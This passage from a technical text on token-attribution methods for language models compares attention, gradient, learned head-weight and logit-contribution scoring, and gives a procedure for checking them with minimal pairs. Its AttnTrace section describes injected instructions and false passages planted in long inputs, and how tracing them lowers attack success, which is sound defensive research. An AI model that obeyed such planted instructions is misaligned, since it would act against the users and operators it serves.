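Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (*Layer-wise Target Propagation*, 2026) compared several rules on Llama-3.1-8B. They set the initial vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded the probability of the right answer. Then they repeated the test, zeroing all the other tokens instead. The table gives the second result minus the first, summarised over different numbers of top-ranked tokens, so higher is better.

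| Rule | Recalling a fact | Question about a passage | Sentiment of a film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Plain averaging did better than every standard gradient method here, unlike in the 2019 experiments on classifiers. It did nearly as well as the best method on questions about a passage, probably because the model can often copy the answer from the text. It did much worse than the best method on film reviews, where many words express the sentiment.

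Layer-wise Target Propagation takes the direction in the model's output that raises the answer's score and carries it back through a simplified version of each layer to the input tokens. This requires one forward and one backward pass. On the passage questions, it took 129 seconds, while activation patching took 5,371.

### Learning a weight for each head

Summing attention fails when many irrelevant heads dilute the few that matter. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, address this with AT2, a method that learns from ablations how much each head should count:

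1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. For each prompt, hide a random half of the tokens from all heads in all layers and record the probability that the model would still give the same response. Repeat this 32 times with different tokens.
3. Record how much attention each head gives to each input token, averaged over the tokens of the response.
4. Fit one coefficient per head, so that the weighted attention on the tokens left visible predicts the recorded probabilities.
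5. Reuse the coefficients on new prompts without any further ablation.

If head h gives token j an average weight of āₕⱼ and has the coefficient θₕ, the token's score is

τⱼ = Σₕ θₕ · āₕⱼ, summed over all heads in all layers

The fit starts with equal coefficients, which is plain averaging, and adjusts them to raise the correlation between predicted and measured effects. In the earlier example with four heads, a coefficient of 1 for head 4 and .05 for the others would give scores of .81 for "keys", .19 for the start token and .07 for "cabinet", so the sink drops down the ranking without a separate correction.

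Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two metrics. The top-5 drop is how much the log probability of the response falls when they remove the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences. The linear datamodeling score also tests the scores outside the top five. To compute it, they ablated random parts of the input many times, added up the scores of the tokens left in place each time, and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities.

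AT2 consistently did better than plain averaging and a gradient baseline on both metrics, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each prompt, which takes at least 32 runs per prompt. Plain averaging was especially poor on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

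The fit takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new prompt then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights. The fit saves compute over running 32 ablations per prompt only after about 2,000 prompts, so it makes little sense for someone who wants to explain a single answer.

The method has limits that more training would not remove. It ignores interactions between tokens, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out. Attention also reflects the whole range of likely next words, so if "cat" and "dog" are both probable, the heads may attend to tokens relevant to either. The score counts only attention from the response, so it can miss a negation that affects the answer through other words.

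### Noisy averages and divided attention

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) looks for the passages in a long input that caused a harmful or false output. Averaging attention over all the tokens in a passage worked less well than it could, because only a few tokens, often periods, had informative weights, and because the model split its attention among passages that pushed it towards the same output. If m tokens have identical keys, none can receive more than 1/m of a head's attention.

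AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest weights in each passage. It also draws a random 40% of the passages and scores them. It repeats this 30 times and averages the results. If an attacker inserts the same instruction five times, about two copies remain in a typical draw, so each can receive more attention.

The table shows what share of the five highest-ranked passages the attacker had inserted, with the time per prompt in brackets. In one test the attacker repeated an instruction five times, and in the other they inserted five passages supporting a false answer.

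| Method | Repeated instruction | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.77 (2.1 s) | 0.75 (0.8 s) |
| AT2 | 0.87 (2.6 s) | 0.66 (1.5 s) |
| Gradient | 0.06 (8.8 s) | 0.33 (1.6 s) |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 (192.1 s) | 0.27 (27.1 s) |
| Keeping one passage at a time | 0.94 (4.2 s) | 0.77 (2.1 s) |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 (21.7 s) | 0.95 (8.1 s) |

Removing one passage at a time was slow, and it did badly because the other four copies still produced the output. Keeping one passage at a time worked well because each copy was enough on its own.

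AT2 scored below plain averaging on all three datasets with false passages. Wang and colleagues suspect the useful heads differ between tasks. If they do, coefficients learned from general instructions may transfer less reliably than Cohen-Wang and colleagues found.

A passage that an attacker inserted may not have affected the output, but a removal test supports AttnTrace's rankings. With three copies of an inserted instruction in the input, the attack succeeded in 77% of cases. After the researchers removed the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it succeeded in 1%. AttnTrace identifies passages rather than words, so its top tokens shouldn't serve as a word-level explanation.

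### Scoring what a head writes towards the answer

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) studied questions whose answers must be inferred from the text. For example, a model may have to read a phrase about the Eiffel Tower to answer "Yuki". In their illustration, one head gives this phrase an attention weight of .30 but copies nothing that favours "Yuki". Another head gives it a weight of only .08 but adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki".

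The contribution of position j through one head is

φⱼ = aⱼ · (u · vⱼ)

Here u is the direction in the model's output that raises the logit of the answer, and v is the value vector after the head's output matrix is applied. This score compares v with u, whereas contribution weights compare v with the head's own output. To rank heads, Gema and colleagues subtract the average contribution of the rest of the text from that of the relevant passage, so they need to know the answer and its supporting passage in advance.

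On Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads ranked highest by the new method lowered the answer score from 0.401 to zero. Disabling 50 heads chosen by their attention to the relevant passage, using the same comparison with the rest of the text, lowered it to 0.148. The new ranking was also clearly better on two other models, and the two rankings were about equal on another two. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention ranking was better. Disabling its top 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the new ranking's top 20.

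What a head copies is therefore useful to know, but it isn't always a better guide than the head's attention, possibly because φ measures only the direct path to the output. The experiments also rank heads rather than tokens. Summing φ over all heads would give each token a score, but that score could also miss information that reaches the output indirectly.

### Gradient-based estimates

A common gradient-based score multiplies a token's initial vector x by the gradient of the answer's log probability:

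scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂ log p(answer)/∂xᵢ

If the output were a linear function of the vector, this estimate would equal the effect of setting the vector to zero. A real model's output is not linear, so the estimate can be far off. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* with the function log(1 + eᶻ). Its slope at z = −8 is about 0.0003, so the gradient estimate for raising z by 10 is an increase of about 0.003, while the actual increase is 2.13.

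HETA adds the curvature at the current point, but in this example that raises the estimate only to .02. It also masks each token and measures the change in the next-token probabilities, which would catch the effect but takes one model run per token. HETA then multiplies the result by a share based on attention rollout, so a token with a low share can score low even when masking it changes the output a lot.

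Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradient at several points between a neutral baseline and the actual input. Gradient Shapley also combines gradients from several such points, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as typically less sensitive to the gradient at the input itself. Both methods require more computation than a single gradient, and their results depend on the baseline.

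*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to estimate two effects for each token in a model's written reasoning. Necessity is how much setting the token's stored state to zero lowers the answer's log probability. Sufficiency is how much copying the token's stored state into the final position raises the answer's log probability when the model sees only the question. Estimating both effects for every token takes two backward passes.

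To check the estimates, the researchers ran the interventions on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 30% of tokens with the highest estimated necessity included 72% of those with the highest measured necessity, compared with 30% expected by chance. The figure for sufficiency was 68%.

They then used the combined score to shorten reasoning texts and trained models on the shortened texts. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.4% of its accuracy with the combined score, 35.1% with attention rollout, and 45.2% with attention summed over heads and layers. The gaps were much smaller on competition problems. In a separate analysis on the smaller model, the combined score kept 75% of the numbers in the reasoning and rollout kept 22%, which may explain much of the difference in accuracy. These results concern stored states and training data, so they don't show that the score would find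 a negation in a prompt.

### A checking procedure

Any of these rules can fail on a particular kind of prompt, so it needs a test on the kinds that matter. The following procedure works for every rule.

1. Build minimal pairs for negation, agreement and names, such as "Never" against "Always", "keys" against "key", and "France" against "Japan". Both versions should have the same number of tokens. Vary the distance between the changed word and the end of the prompt.
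2. Run both versions in full and record the logit difference LD between the two answers. Set aside pairs in which LD hardly moves, since the changed word doesn't matter to the model there.
3. Apply the rule to one version to select k positions, and use the same positions in the other. Always keep the start token and the final token, and don't count them towards k.
4. Hide the selected tokens from every later position, run the model again and measure how far LD falls.
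5. Hide all the other tokens instead, in both versions, and measure how much of the difference between them survives.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the k most recent tokens, the k most attended tokens and at least 20 random sets of k tokens.
7. Ablate each token on its own and compute the rank correlation between these effects and the rule's scores.
8. Report the results separately for negation, agreement and names, and for each range of distances.

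For step 5, if LD₁ and LD₂ are the logit differences of the two versions, the surviving share is

(LD₁ − LD₂ with only the selected tokens visible) / (LD₁ − LD₂ with everything visible)

If the rule leaves out the only word that differs, the two visible inputs are identical and the share is exactly zero.

Ranking tokens by necessity (the effect of removing them) can give very different results from ranking them by sufficiency (the effect of keeping only them). On 100 reasoning texts, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between the two rankings. The top 30% of the two lists shared 28% of their tokens, about what chance would produce.

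A single k can also be misleading. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) removes tokens group by group, from the highest score to the lowest, and plots the likelihood of the original response. It plots a second curve by starting with all the groups removed and restoring them in the same order. With a good ranking, the first curve falls early and the second rises early. The paper smooths the curves so that the first never rises and the second never falls. Smoothing makes them easier to compare but hides tokens that lower the response's likelihood, so the raw curves are worth checking too.

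The rank correlation in step 7 is usually Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a token's two ranks and n is the number of tokens. Suppose attention ranks the words of "The keys to the cabinet" as "keys", "cabinet", "the", "to", "The", while ablation ranks them as "keys", "cabinet", "to", "The", "the". The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

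Most tokens in a long prompt have almost no effect, so noise determines how they rank. Jantsch and colleagues found the same problem with attention heads. The rank correlation between their scores and activation patching was only 0.39 across all 1,024 heads, but 0.905 across the heads with a real effect. It therefore helps to report the correlation for tokens whose effect exceeds the noise, along with the overlap between the two top-k lists.

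### When deletion, masking and replacement disagree

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the token. For "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet", the options include the following.

| Change | What the model can read | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | The to the cabinet | the noun, its number and the normal sentence structure; later tokens also move up |
| Hide it from all later positions | The … to the cabinet | the noun and its number |
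| Replace it with "key" | The key to the cabinet | the plural |
| Replace it with "locks" | The locks to the cabinet | the choice of noun, but not the plural |

Replacing "keys" with "locks" should hardly affect the choice between "is" and "are", while replacing it with "key" should reverse it. Deleting "keys" may also favour "is", but partly because "cabinet" is then the only noun. All these results can be correct, because each measures the effect of a different change.

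Masking also has two versions. Masking a token from the first layer tests the token itself, while hiding its stored state after the model has processed the full prompt leaves relay positions intact. The two would give opposite results for the order status in Li's experiment.

A test for explaining an output is usually clearest when it replaces tokens to form a minimal pair, because both inputs are normal text. A test for pruning prompts should delete text, as the system will. A test for trimming a cache should hide stored states after the model has processed the prompt.

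### Redundant pairs

Single-token ablation fails when two tokens hold the same information. Suppose a prompt names the customer twice. Removing either mention lowers the logit difference by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 4.0. The interaction is

4.0 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 3.8

Removing random halves of the prompt, as AT2 does during its fit, works better than removing one token at a time. Half the time the other mention is still present, and removing this one causes a drop of only 0.1. The rest of the time the other mention is missing too, and removing this one causes a drop of 4.0 − 0.1 = 3.9. The average is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 3.9 = 2.0, so each mention gets half of the 4.0 drop from removing both.

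Testing random halves of the input becomes less effective as the number of copies grows. If any one of five copies is enough to produce the output, a particular copy makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in 1 of 16 random halves. In that case, keeping one copy at a time is a better test.

Wei and colleagues also tried a version of their method that removes randomly chosen pairs in addition to single units. Testing every pair in a 1,000-token prompt is impractical because there are 499,500 of them, but testing every pair among 20 candidates takes only 190 runs. The candidates should come from attention scores or from a search for repeated words, because single ablations would miss tokens whose effect appears only when they are removed together.

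### A rule that passes on average

Suppose a developer wants to shorten prompts by keeping only the five most attended tokens, and tests this on 100 invented minimal pairs. The model answers both versions of every pair correctly when given the full prompts. The table shows for how many pairs it still answers both correctly when given only the selected tokens.

| What determines the answer | Pairs | Both answers still correct |
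|---|---|---|
| A fact near the end | 70 | 70 |
| A distant subject | 10 | 9 |
| A name | 10 | 9 |
| A negation at the start | 10 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 88 |

The attention rule gives 88 correct pairs, compared with 70 for keeping the last five tokens and an average of 12 for random sets. However, it fails on every negated item.

One of those items is the earlier pair "Never / Always leave the gate open at night. At ten in the evening, the gate should be", which should continue with "closed" for "Never" and "open" for "Always". The rule selects "gate", "open", "night", the second "gate" and "should".

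| Visible tokens | LD with "Never" | LD with "Always" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 |
| Only the selected tokens | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| All except the selected tokens | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

LD is the logit of "closed" minus the logit of "open". With only the selected tokens, the model answers "open" in both versions, so none of the difference remains.

The removal test would not have caught this. Hiding the selected tokens lowers LD from +2.0 to zero in the "Never" version, because the remaining input no longer shows that the question is about an open gate. The selected tokens are necessary but not sufficient without "Never".

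Suppose replacing "should" with "Never" in the list brings the difference back to 4.2, or 84% of the original. The developer could then reserve a place in the list for negation words, which is reasonable for shortening prompts but not for explaining answers. This leaves fewer places for other words, so the developer would need to retest the pairs with distant subjects and names.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

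| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The first token tops every list | It is an attention sink | Leave it out of the ranking, but keep its stored state in the cache |
| Replacing an unlisted early word changes the answer | Other positions relay its information | Count attention from more positions, and confirm with minimal pairs |
| A nearby noun ranks above the subject | Irrelevant heads dominate the sum | Take the maximum over heads, or learn head weights |
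| A list contains only part of a name | The model combines the name at its last token | Extend each selected token to the whole name |
| A period or comma ranks high | It is a sink or a relay | Replace its value vector with one from the other version of the pair; if the answer changes, list the words it summarises |
| Removing the selected tokens changes little | They have little effect, or other tokens repeat their information | Remove the repeated words as well, then compare with random sets |
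| Removal has a large effect, but keeping only the selected tokens fails | The list lacks a word that the others need | Check whether it includes the word that differs between the two versions |
| Every copy of a repeated fact scores near zero | Single ablation misses redundancy | Keep one copy at a time, or remove several together |
| The gradient is near zero, but replacement has a large effect | The output responds to large changes but not to small ones | Use the measured effect of the replacement |
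| Learned head weights fail on a new task | The task relies on other heads | Fit them again on examples of that task |
| The average is good, but one kind of prompt always fails | That kind is rare in the test set | Report each kind separately, and require both versions of a pair to be correct |
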